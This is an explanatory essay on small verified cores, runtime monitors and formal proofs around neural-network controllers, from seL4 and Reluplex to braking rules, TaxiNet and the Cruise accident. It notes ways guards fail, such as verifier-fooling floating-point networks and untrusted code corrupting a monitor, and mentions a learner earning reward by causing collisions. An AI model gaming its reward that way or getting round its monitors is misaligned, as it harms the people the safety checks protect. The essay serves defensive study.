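# Small Trusted Cores Around Neural Networks: How Much of a Safety Guarantee Survives

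## Trusted computing bases, and what changes when a neural network is added

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system consists of all the parts whose failure could break the property the designers want to guarantee. The idea grew out of American military computer security in the 1970s and 1980s, and it mainly helps engineers decide where to focus their effort. They keep the TCB small and check it thoroughly, in the best cases by proving its code correct, and accept that the rest of the system will be large and full of bugs. Researchers have since tried the same approach on systems that contain neural networks, using a small verified core to limit the damage that a large learned component can do when nobody can prove its behaviour correct. How well this works depends mostly on what the core must accept from the network.

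### Trusted and trustworthy

The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for rating secure computers. Its glossary, in the *Orange Book Preamble*, defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. The same entry says that correct enforcement also depends on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. Even a flawless TCB will release secret files to the wrong person if a clerk has recorded the wrong clearance. In many newer designs, a neural network supplies such inputs many times a second.

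*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the TCB as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. The paper also shows how to keep the TCB small. Deciding whether to grant a request for a file may require searching databases and exchanging messages with distant servers, but none of that machinery needs to be trusted if the search produces evidence that a very simple algorithm can check. Only the checking algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the encryption keys belong in the TCB.

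They admitted that "harmlessly" is a little too strong, because a broken untrusted part can still make the system wrongly refuse access. It cannot make the system wrongly grant access, a property they called "fail-secure". A wrongful refusal is a nuisance on a file server, but for a car at speed it is much less clear which action counts as the refusal.

A component is "trusted" in this sense if its failure would break the guarantee, whether or not anyone has a good reason to rely on it. It is trustworthy if there is evidence that it will not fail. Every program on a laptop relies on the operating system, so the operating system is trusted, even though it regularly needs security patches. Moving a neural network into the TCB makes the network trusted, but does not provide any evidence that it will not fail.

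### Small enough to check

The case for keeping the trusted part of a system small goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The threat was a malicious user with permission to write and run programs. Every known attempt by "tiger teams" of testers to break into existing systems had succeeded, but even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure.

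Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The panel required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The report then assessed a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but that check was off when the operating system's supervisor handled input and output for the program, so the check did not always run. If the supervisor is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Anderson also stated that the concept does not cover identifying users, guarding the building,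 protecting the communication lines, or ensuring that the hardware works.

By 1981 several groups had built security kernels on this plan and run into a new difficulty, which Rushby (1981) explained with a printer queue in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*. The queue program has to read files of every classification, so it runs at the highest level. The policy forbids high-level programs from altering lower-level files, so the program cannot delete those files after printing them. Designers got round this by exempting the program from the policy and calling it a "trusted process". Once such exemptions exist, designers have to verify the kernel and all the trusted processes together, and Rushby complained that nobody had stated precisely what to prove about the combination.

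His remedy started from an imagined system of physically separate machines, one per user, each wired only to a shared file server. Only the file server must then be trusted, because the other machines have no wires through which to leak anything. A "separation kernel" reproduces this arrangement on a single processor and is independent of the security policy. His occupied about 5,000 words of memory. Its designers kept it that small partly by banning direct memory access (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without passing through the processor's protections.

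Another of Rushby's examples closely resembles the designs that now surround neural networks. A device encrypts traffic between a computer and a network, but packet headers must bypass the encryption unit unencrypted. The software on the computer's side was too large and complex to verify, so the designers put a small "censor" on the bypass to check that the traffic looks like legitimate headers and not like raw user data. The censor is the only software that needs to be trusted. It does not stop every leak, and Rushby claimed only that a fairly simple censor can reduce the capacity for leaks to an acceptable level.

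Kernels were hard to keep small in practice. In *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, Rushby (1984) still found them "rather large, complex, and unstructured" and proposed splitting the trusted functions into layers.

### What a full proof costs: seL4

The best-known TCB made small enough for a proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel that manages little more than memory, threads, messages between programs, and access rights. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code always follows an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. The abstract specification leaves some choices open. For instance, it lets the scheduler pick any thread that is ready to run. A more detailed specification fixes this choice to a priority scheme, which the C code implements with pointers and queues. The proof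 shows first that the detailed specification allows only behavior the abstract one permits, and then that the C code does only what the detailed one permits.

*Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that in 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of C covered. Design, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, though the group thought it could repeat the work in under 10. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144.

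Klein and colleagues modelled user programs as able to change anything within their reach in any way, so the proof covers every program, "benign, buggy, or malicious". The kernel's guarantee therefore holds even if an untrusted neural network runs as an ordinary program on seL4. But the guarantee concerns memory and access rights, not whether the network's commands steer a car safely.

Even here plenty stays trusted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes for granted:

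- about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, and 1,200 lines of boot code;
- hardware that behaves as the formal model predicts, with correct management of its caches and address translation;
- devices with DMA that do not overwrite the kernel (the hole that Rushby's example closed by banning DMA outright);
- a set of conditions on how the kernel uses virtual memory, which the developers compiled by hand and which the machine does not check for completeness.

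The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing channels. All the proofs assume that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked them correctly, though the developers think problems are much more likely to come from the hardware-level assumptions. In 2009 the list of assumptions also included the correctness of the C compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiled binary, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there.

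### Why a perception network resists the same treatment

seL4 could be proved correct because it was small and people could write down what it should do. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images has neither advantage.

Engineers can specify a kernel operation by stating which parts of memory it changes and how. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state, for every possible array of pixel values, whether it shows a pedestrian. Nobody can write such a specification, so engineers train a network on labelled photographs instead.

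Verification researchers therefore often prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one image x\* and prove that every image x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x\*. The proof does not show that the label is correct. If the network mistakes a photograph of a pedestrian for an empty road, it may give the same wrong label to every image within ε of that photograph.

The distance ε is also a poor measure of how camera images change outdoors. A slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel, so an ε large enough to cover it would be too loose to be useful, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. They instead describe how each object in the image rotates and shifts as the system's state changes, and use this to derive sound bounds on where an image-driven controller can take the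 system. They demonstrated the method on CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot, standard toy problems in which, unlike in a street scene, a few angles and positions determine the whole image.

Network size also makes verification difficult. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, x), so a positive input passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. Each unit has two modes, so verifying a network with n units can involve as many as 2ⁿ cases, each a simple linear problem. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so we should not expect an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

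### ACAS Xu, a network small enough to verify

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified a family of networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and engineers had explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification had relied on tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a bad output for an untested input.

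Reluplex proves a property by searching for an input that violates it. It writes the network as linear equations and treats each ReLU as a pair of variables, its input and its output. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, handles the equations. Reluplex lets pairs temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs them one at a time, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing the same pair five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If the search covers every case without finding a violation, the property holds. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none within four hours.

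The properties of real interest took longer. These are seven of the ten that Katz and colleagues tried:

| Property | Networks tried | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Held in 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Held in 1, failed in 35 | 23 hours |
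| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | Held in all | 8 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (second version) | 42 | Held in all | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

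The property in the second row failed in 35 networks. These networks lean strongly towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and this behaviour was afterwards judged acceptable, so the property was set aside and the networks were kept. That may well have been the right decision, but it means that people were unsure of the specification even for a problem with five numerical inputs and some plane geometry.

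Even where the property held, much of the system still had to be trusted. The five inputs come from sensors, and if the sensors put the intruder in the wrong place, the aircraft may collide even though the theorem is true. The theorem also covers only a single advisory for a single input, not the flight that follows. Estornell and colleagues write the whole loop as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(o(xₜ))), where o turns the state x into an observation, π is the controller and f is the physics. A proof that two aircraft never collide needs bounds on all three, but Reluplex dealt only with π.

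The verifier also had to be trusted. Reluplex was a proof-of-concept program built on a modified linear-programming library. It used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds real numbers, because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error and restored its equations when the error passed 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues said that this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

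Floating-point error can invalidate the guarantees of neural network verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched systematically for inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims and found them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argued that careful rounding inside the verifier does not help enough. Verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network is a floating-point program whose results depend on the order of operations. In double precision, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on such details, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed network would do. These networks were built to deceive verifiers,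 so the result does not show that an honestly trained network will go wrong, but it does mean that the TCB includes the deployment hardware and software. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound, as one possible solution.

### Direct verification by 2026

The tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's 2026 competition, uses a graphics processor to compute linear upper and lower bounds through the network's layers, and splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. It handles transformers, the architecture behind language models, as well as plain ReLU networks. The benchmarks still include ACAS Xu, along with the much larger image classifier VGG-16 and a vision transformer. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call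 neural network verification an open problem.

Their scoring rules give a fair idea of how far to trust the tools themselves. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The organisers usually do not know the correct answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Under the tolerances of earlier years, two contradictory answers could in principle both have counted as correct. The 2026 rules require each claimed violation to be run on a fixed software version, though the organisers concede that borderline cases may still come out differently elsewhere.

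Verification tools can now handle larger networks, but they still typically check whether small changes to one image change its label. Making the tools faster does not provide a specification of "pedestrian".

### Where the network stands

The alternative is to leave the network unverified and prove properties of the code around it. The value of the proof then depends on what the network passes to the core.

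A network may propose actions, as when a learned controller suggests an acceleration and a runtime monitor (a program that checks proposed actions as the system runs) either passes it on or brakes instead. The network is then like a user program on seL4. The proof can allow it to suggest anything, but the monitor needs to know where the obstacles are.

If a network supplies that knowledge, it is supplying facts, as the clerk who records clearances did. The core correctly processes whatever it receives, but it cannot detect a wrong distance without other evidence to compare it with, so the proof has to assume a limit on the network's errors. For a camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft, researchers call such a limit a perception contract.

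A network can also supply rules, as when a language model translates a company's written policy into logic for the core to enforce. The core will correctly enforce even a wrong rule, so the mistake spoils every decision the rule governs until somebody notices, whereas a wrong fact spoils only one.

Finally, a network can supply proofs, which a small checking program accepts or rejects. The network takes the role of the untrusted searcher in Lampson and colleagues' arrangement, and a bad proof only wastes time. Users then have to trust the statement being proved instead of the network. If the network also wrote that statement, it has supplied a rule as well as a proof.

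Real systems mix these roles. A car may have one network that proposes the steering and another that reports obstacles. A monitor that makes the steering network harmless does not protect against errors in the one that reports obstacles.

### The conditional guarantee

All these designs prove a statement of the same form, and it is an old one. The Orange Book glossary already asked for a proof that a system which starts secure stays secure "if all assumptions required by the model hold". Write A for the assumption about the core's inputs and S for the safety property. The core comes with a proof that A implies S. It follows that S can fail only when A fails or when some other trusted part fails. If the other parts are sound, every occasion on which S fails is also an occasion on which A fails, and so

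P(S fails) ≤ P(A fails).

If the other trusted parts fail with probability q, the right-hand side becomes P(A fails) + q. Neither version requires the failures to be independent.

This is an upper limit, and the true figure may be far lower, since a network that misjudges the distance to a faraway car usually does no harm. But when A concerns the output of a network, the number on the right has to be measured because it can't be proved. The network's error rate, which the proof was supposed to make less important, therefore limits what the proof can guarantee.

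It also matters which event the probability refers to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perception network violates A on one camera frame in a million, and the camera takes ten frames a second. An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the chance that A fails at least once in that hour could be as high as 3.6 percent, which is a terrible bound on the chance of a crash. A better bound requires proving safety from a weaker assumption, such as that the network is never wrong on five frames in a row. Weaker assumptions fail less often, but they make safety harder to prove. Assuming that the network is always right makes the proof easy but leaves a nearly worthless bound.

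An error rate measured on ordinary driving or documents is also an unreliable guide when an attacker can choose the inputs. One who finds an input that breaks A can present it repeatedly, and P(A fails) for that system is then close to 1, whatever the error rate on the test set was.

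## A learning controller under a proved braking rule

A car that must not hit a stationary obstacle is the simplest physical example of the conditional guarantee, because the assumption about inputs mainly concerns one number, the distance to the obstacle.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were guarding untrusted controllers long before neural networks drove cars. Lui Sha and colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on equipment that must not fail, and Sha made the general case for it in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. An untrusted controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, normally runs the system. A simple fallback controller stands by, and a switching test determines at every step which of the two acts.

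The test must show that the fallback controller could still keep the system safe, which is stricter than showing that the system is safe now. A car 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s has not crashed yet, but its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, put a neural network in the untrusted role. One of their two test systems was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm keeps upright. The network, with 769 parameters, ran under Linux. The monitor and the fallback controller ran under a small real-time operating system on the same chip, and a hypervisor isolated the two operating systems from each other. The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. Nesti and colleagues computed an ellipsoid of states, xᵀPx < 1, from which the fallback controller can bring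 the rod back to vertical. The monitor takes control away from the network when the state leaves the ellipsoid, and gives it back only when xᵀPx drops below 0.1, to keep the controllers from repeatedly swapping.

This test checks only the present state, so one bad command could carry the rod from inside the ellipsoid to a point beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They left the prediction out because processor time was limited, the ellipsoid is a cautious estimate, and the problem never came up in their experiments. Those are sensible engineering reasons, but the problem's absence from experiments doesn't prove that it can't occur.

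### Deriving the rule

For a car, the one-step prediction is easy to do by hand. Let the car travel at speed v, at distance d from the obstacle. Its brakes can slow it at a rate of b, its engine can speed it up at a rate of at most A, and the controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. If the controller commands full acceleration, the monitor must account for the car accelerating for all T seconds before anything can intervene.

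In that time the car covers T·v + A·T²/2 and reaches the speed v + A·T. Braking from there takes another (v + A·T)²/(2b). The car may therefore accelerate only if

d ≥ T·v + A·T²/2 + (v + A·T)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives the usual form of the rule:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(A·T²/2 + T·v).

The first term is the braking distance from the present speed. The second is the price of waiting one more interval before braking.

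With v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the braking distance is 400/12, or 33.3 m. The second term is 4/3 × (0.01 + 2), or about 2.7 m. The car may accelerate if the obstacle is at least 36 m away, and otherwise it must brake.

The required distance depends heavily on constants that somebody has to get right. If the controller decides only once a second, the distance rises to 61 m. If the road is wet and braking is limited to 3 m/s², it is 70 m. A monitor still set for 6 m/s² on that wet road will allow the car to accelerate 36 m from the obstacle, and the car will then hit it at about 14 m/s with its brakes fully on.

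### From the rule to a theorem

The computer scientist André Platzer and his colleagues have developed a logic for proving such rules, called differential dynamic logic. Its programs mix ordinary commands with differential equations. In this notation the car looks like this:

```
( ( ?rule; a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)  ∪  a := −b );
  t := 0;
  { d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T } )*
```

A question mark introduces a condition that must hold for the run to continue. The command a := * sets the acceleration to any real number whatever, and the sign ∪ offers a choice between two branches. So the controller may pick any acceleration between −b and A if the braking rule holds, and may always brake fully. The line in braces describes the physics for at most T seconds, and the final star repeats the whole loop any number of times. The safety theorem has the form

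initial conditions → [program] d ≥ 0,

where the square brackets mean "after every possible run".

The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves. The invariant here is v² ≤ 2b·d, meaning the car can still stop in time. It implies d ≥ 0, since v² is never negative. Full braking preserves it because each metre travelled reduces both v² and 2b·d by 2b. Full acceleration preserves it because the rule allows it only when the car could still stop after T seconds, and a gentler acceleration or a shorter interval covers less distance and ends at a lower speed. KeYmaera X, the group's theorem prover, can usually complete proofs about models like this one automatically once a person supplies the invariant.

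The learned controller appears in this program only as `a := *`. The program omits the network's weights, architecture and training data because the theorem covers every number the network could output. An untrained network, or one that an attacker has rewritten, is therefore as safe as a good one. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the proof, whereas Reluplex would need a new search each time.

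### The monitor and its machine code

A braking rule proved safe in a model still has to be enforced on the real car. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) showed how to derive the runtime check from the proved model, so that no programmer has to write it by hand and risk an error. The derivation starts from a logical formula that is true when some run of the model's controller leads from the state before a decision to the state after it. Proof rules then simplify the formula until only arithmetic on measured numbers is left. For the car, the check would amount to requiring that either the new acceleration is −b, or the braking rule holds and the new acceleration lies between −b and A. In both cases the decision must leave the distance and speed unchanged, so the controller cannot pass the check by altering the measurements.

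The model monitor also compares successive measurements with the equations of motion. It can detect that the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, though perhaps too late. Mitsch and Platzer also describe a prediction monitor, which requires enough margin to stay safe despite a stated amount of disturbance. They say some such limit is unavoidable because no monitor can guarantee safety if reality may depart from the model without bound between two measurements.

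In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to machine code and ran the result on a small wheeled robot. The robot is slow enough to stop almost at once, so its braking rule is d ≥ T·V, where V is its top speed. The pipeline builds a sandbox that reads the sensors, calls the untrusted controller, checks its decision, and stops the robot if the check fails. The sandbox represents each real number as a pair of 32-bit integers that enclose the true value, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown, and it treats "unknown" as a failure. CakeML, a compiler proved correct, turns the sandbox into code for ARM or x64 processors. A separate verified checker rechecks the KeYmaera X proof, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot, so a bug in KeYmaera X alone cannot let a false theorem through.

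In the experiments the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 cm/s. With a control cycle of up to 220 milliseconds, the rule allows driving only while d is at least 5.5 cm. One test controller was designed to jump to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm, below the threshold, because the robot can cross it between two checks. The robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. In simulation the sandbox tolerated small sensor disturbances and raised an alarm when the disturbances were large or an obstacle moved adversarially. After such an alarm its response is only best-effort, because the physical assumptions of the proof no longer hold.

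The trusted computing base that Bohrer and colleagues list still includes the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines), a hand-written parser, a solver for real arithmetic, and the translation of definitions from one proof assistant to the other. They also assume that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory.

That last assumption can fail. In *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, a talk at the Software Engineering Institute, de Niz (2020) pointed out that a bug or an attack in the unverified part can corrupt a verified guard, or delay it until a correct command comes too late. He proposed a hypervisor that protects the guard's memory and a tamper-proof timer that triggers the guard's own command if the untrusted code misses its deadline. A kernel such as seL4 could provide the memory protection. The timer matters just as much, because the braking rule fails if T is longer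 than the value assumed in the proof.

The largest assumption is in a few lines of the formal specification, which define the sensor-reading function as returning the true state of the world. On the actual robot, this function calls a driver for a laser rangefinder. The rangefinder is accurate to within 3 cm, and the robot keeps a safety margin of about that size. But the rangefinder detects obstacles only about 94 percent of the time, and no margin covers the ones it misses. The physics check doesn't catch these misses either. It requires the new distance reading to be at least a certain value, so it catches an obstacle that is nearer than expected, but an obstacle that vanishes from the readings passes the check because it makes the distance look larger.

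### Learning inside the rule

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by letting it try actions and rewarding the good ones, so the controller normally learns to avoid crashes by crashing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) places the monitors around the learner during training. Before each decision, its method, Justified Speculative Control, checks whether the last step agreed with the physical model. If it did, the learner may choose only among actions that the controller monitor accepts, and the safety theorem carries over to all of training.

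If the last step did not agree with the model, the learner may try any action, whereas VeriPhy brakes in the same situation. Fulton and Platzer reason that once the model is wrong, the proof no longer shows that the "safe" actions are safe, so the learner may as well look for a way back to familiar conditions. Whether that is wise depends on the system; on a motorway, most people would probably still prefer the car to brake.

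They tested the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. After 100,000 training steps, they started the learned controller from each of 12,848 states. They then repeated the experiment with a fault that the model did not include, in which the simulator shifted the cars' relative position by 2 units with 5 percent probability.

| Training | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
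|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Learning under the monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Ordinary learning, with faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |
| Learning under the monitors, with faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |

The theorem predicts the zero crashes. The five crashes are also consistent with it, since the faults break its assumption about physics, and it is encouraging that there were so few. But the guarded controller lost the car ahead from 96 percent of the starting states. The proof rules out collisions but doesn't guarantee that the car makes progress. The learner was also a simple table of values for each state and action, not a neural network. The theorem applies either way, but the driving results are little evidence of how well a modern network would do under the same rule.

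### When nobody can write the rule

The braking rule exists because the equations for a car's motion along a line can be solved by hand. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to supply the invariant. This network computes a barrier function B, which gives every state a number that is zero or more in the starting states and negative in the unsafe ones. A further condition on how B changes as the system moves ensures that B never falls below zero. The car's invariant is also a barrier function, with B = 2b·d − v².

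A learned barrier function may be wrong, and checking it everywhere soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check the function during operation, and only where the system may soon be. At each observation, their monitor computes a region containing every state the system could soon reach, and a verifier tests the barrier conditions on that region. If the system needs h seconds to get to safety, the monitor provably warns in time when each check covers the next h seconds plus two observation intervals and finishes within one interval. They demonstrated the method on a simulated satellite rendezvous.

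The second network supplies a certificate in this design, so a bad certificate should cause a false alarm rather than an accident. The design still assumes that a working fail-safe manoeuvre exists. It also assumes that the monitor observes the true state, just as the braking rule relies on the true d.

### When a vision network supplies the distance

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that the monitor receives the true state. The learner receives only images. A separate object-detection network turns each image into a list of object positions, and the monitor applies a proved rule to this estimate. When the learner proposes an unsafe action, the system replaces it with a randomly chosen safe one.

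The proof allows for a detector that misplaces objects by a limited amount. Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to 5 m. The monitor subtracts 5 m from every reading before it applies the rule, so the car in the example may accelerate only if the reading is at least 41 m, instead of 36 m. The obstacle is then at least 36 m away even in the worst case, so the guarantee still holds.

Hunt and colleagues give the rule with this margin as an introductory example:

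2B(x − o − ε) > v² + (a + B)(a·T² + 2T·v).

Here B is the braking rate, x − o is the gap and ε is the margin. Setting a to A and dividing by 2B gives the braking rule above, with ε subtracted from the distance. The model printed around the formula contains a slip. Its x increases as the car moves, so the gap x − o can only grow and the car is driving away from the obstacle. A theorem prover would rightly accept a proof that this car never crashes, which shows how easily a sound proof can be about the wrong model. The experiments used other models, so the slip does not affect their results.

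The proof assumes that every object lies within ε of its detected position, so it does not cover objects that the detector misses, because they have no detected position. The detector reports an object only where its score reaches 0.5. An obstacle that scores 0.49 is therefore left off the list, and the monitor applies the rule to whatever lies behind it. If the next visible object is 100 m further on, the reading is wrong by 100 m. Covering that error would take a 100 m margin, and a car that kept one could hardly drive in traffic.

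Detecting the obstacle late may not prevent a collision. If the detector misses it until the car is 30 m away at 20 m/s, the car needs 33 m to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that the *detected* positions always satisfy the safety condition, which can remain true right up to the collision.

In four simple simulated games, the guard worked perfectly. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, served as the comparison, and the figures are medians over at least four runs:

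| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO alone | Unsafe actions, with guard | Reward, PPO alone | Reward, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect some symbols, avoid others | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clean up a room with obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

The guard hardly reduced the learner's reward, and in cruise control the reward nearly doubled. In the cleaning task, an unguarded learner can earn extra reward by hitting obstacles, because collisions create new messes that it is rewarded for clearing up.

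Detecting objects is easy in these games. The objects never change size, and one picture of each, pasted onto a background in many positions, was enough to train the detector. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions "mild and reasonable for most practical systems", which is fair for the games. But one assumption is that the detector never misses anything. On a street, with darkness, rain and pedestrians behind parked vans, ensuring that is most of the safety problem. Hunt and colleagues suggest hardening the detector against adversarial inputs as a next step. Other researchers have tried to bound a camera network's errors for a taxiing aircraft, and to catch missed obstacles with a second, simpler detector.

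### San Francisco, October 2023

A 2023 accident in San Francisco shows what can happen when a fixed rule acts on a wrong perception. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes, and Cruise published Exponent's findings in January 2024 with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

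The Cruise car was travelling at about 19 mph and had barely begun to slow when it struck her. A braking rule would not have prevented the collision. At that speed, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 6 m to stop. The proof above also covers stationary obstacles, not people who suddenly land in front of the car.

The car then stopped, but started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found that the car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, but to keep it in place after a frontal one. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout, but the software stopped tracking her as a pedestrian.

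Nobody had formally verified this response logic, so the accident does not refute any theorem. But a proof would not have helped her. Software proved to pull over after every side impact and stay put after every frontal one would have done the same thing that night, because the impact was misclassified. Pulling over was also the wrong choice of safe action, though a designer could reasonably have chosen it as the fallback, since it is cautious after most minor collisions.

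Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software to keep the car stationary in such cases. In its recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the company estimated that without the change a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

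## A taxiing aircraft steered by a camera network

Boeing has been developing an experimental system that uses a camera and a neural network called TaxiNet to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. The controller gets all its information about the aircraft's position from the network, whereas the braking rule assumed that the distance to the obstacle was known. Researchers have found three ways to prove properties of the whole control loop without verifying the network itself.

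TaxiNet has 24 layers. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and returns two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and its heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A conventional controller turns these into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. In the version studied by Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, the controller sets the turning rate to

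u = tan(−0.74·p̂ − 0.44·θ̂),

where p̂ is the estimated distance and θ̂ the estimated heading error. Both terms steer the aircraft back towards the line.

Boeing wanted two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centreline, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from it, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre back. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's average error was about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees.

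### Error rates in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, took the camera and the network out of the model and put a table of probabilities in their place. They divided the distance into five intervals, from far left to far right, and the heading into three. Then they ran TaxiNet on the 11,108 images and counted how often it reported each interval for each true one. Such a count is called a confusion matrix. For the heading, it gives these rates:

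| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The controller and the aircraft's motion become small tables too. For example, if the estimate is "on the line, pointing left", the controller turns right. The result is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, computes the chance that the chain breaks one of the two limits within a given number of steps. It does this for thirty steps in less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the chain depends on the number of intervals, not the size of the network.

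The published probabilities let us trace one failure by hand. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead. With probability 0.27 the controller wrongly turns right, mostly because the network often classifies "straight" as "left". The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, so it should turn left. With probability 0.20 it goes straight instead and moves further right, and with probability 0.17 it goes straight again and leaves the taxiway. The chance of this sequence, which takes the aircraft from a perfect start to off the taxiway in three decisions, is about 0.9 percent. That is far too high for an aircraft, though the model is crude because each wrong turn moves the aircraft sideways by a whole interval, which is several metres.

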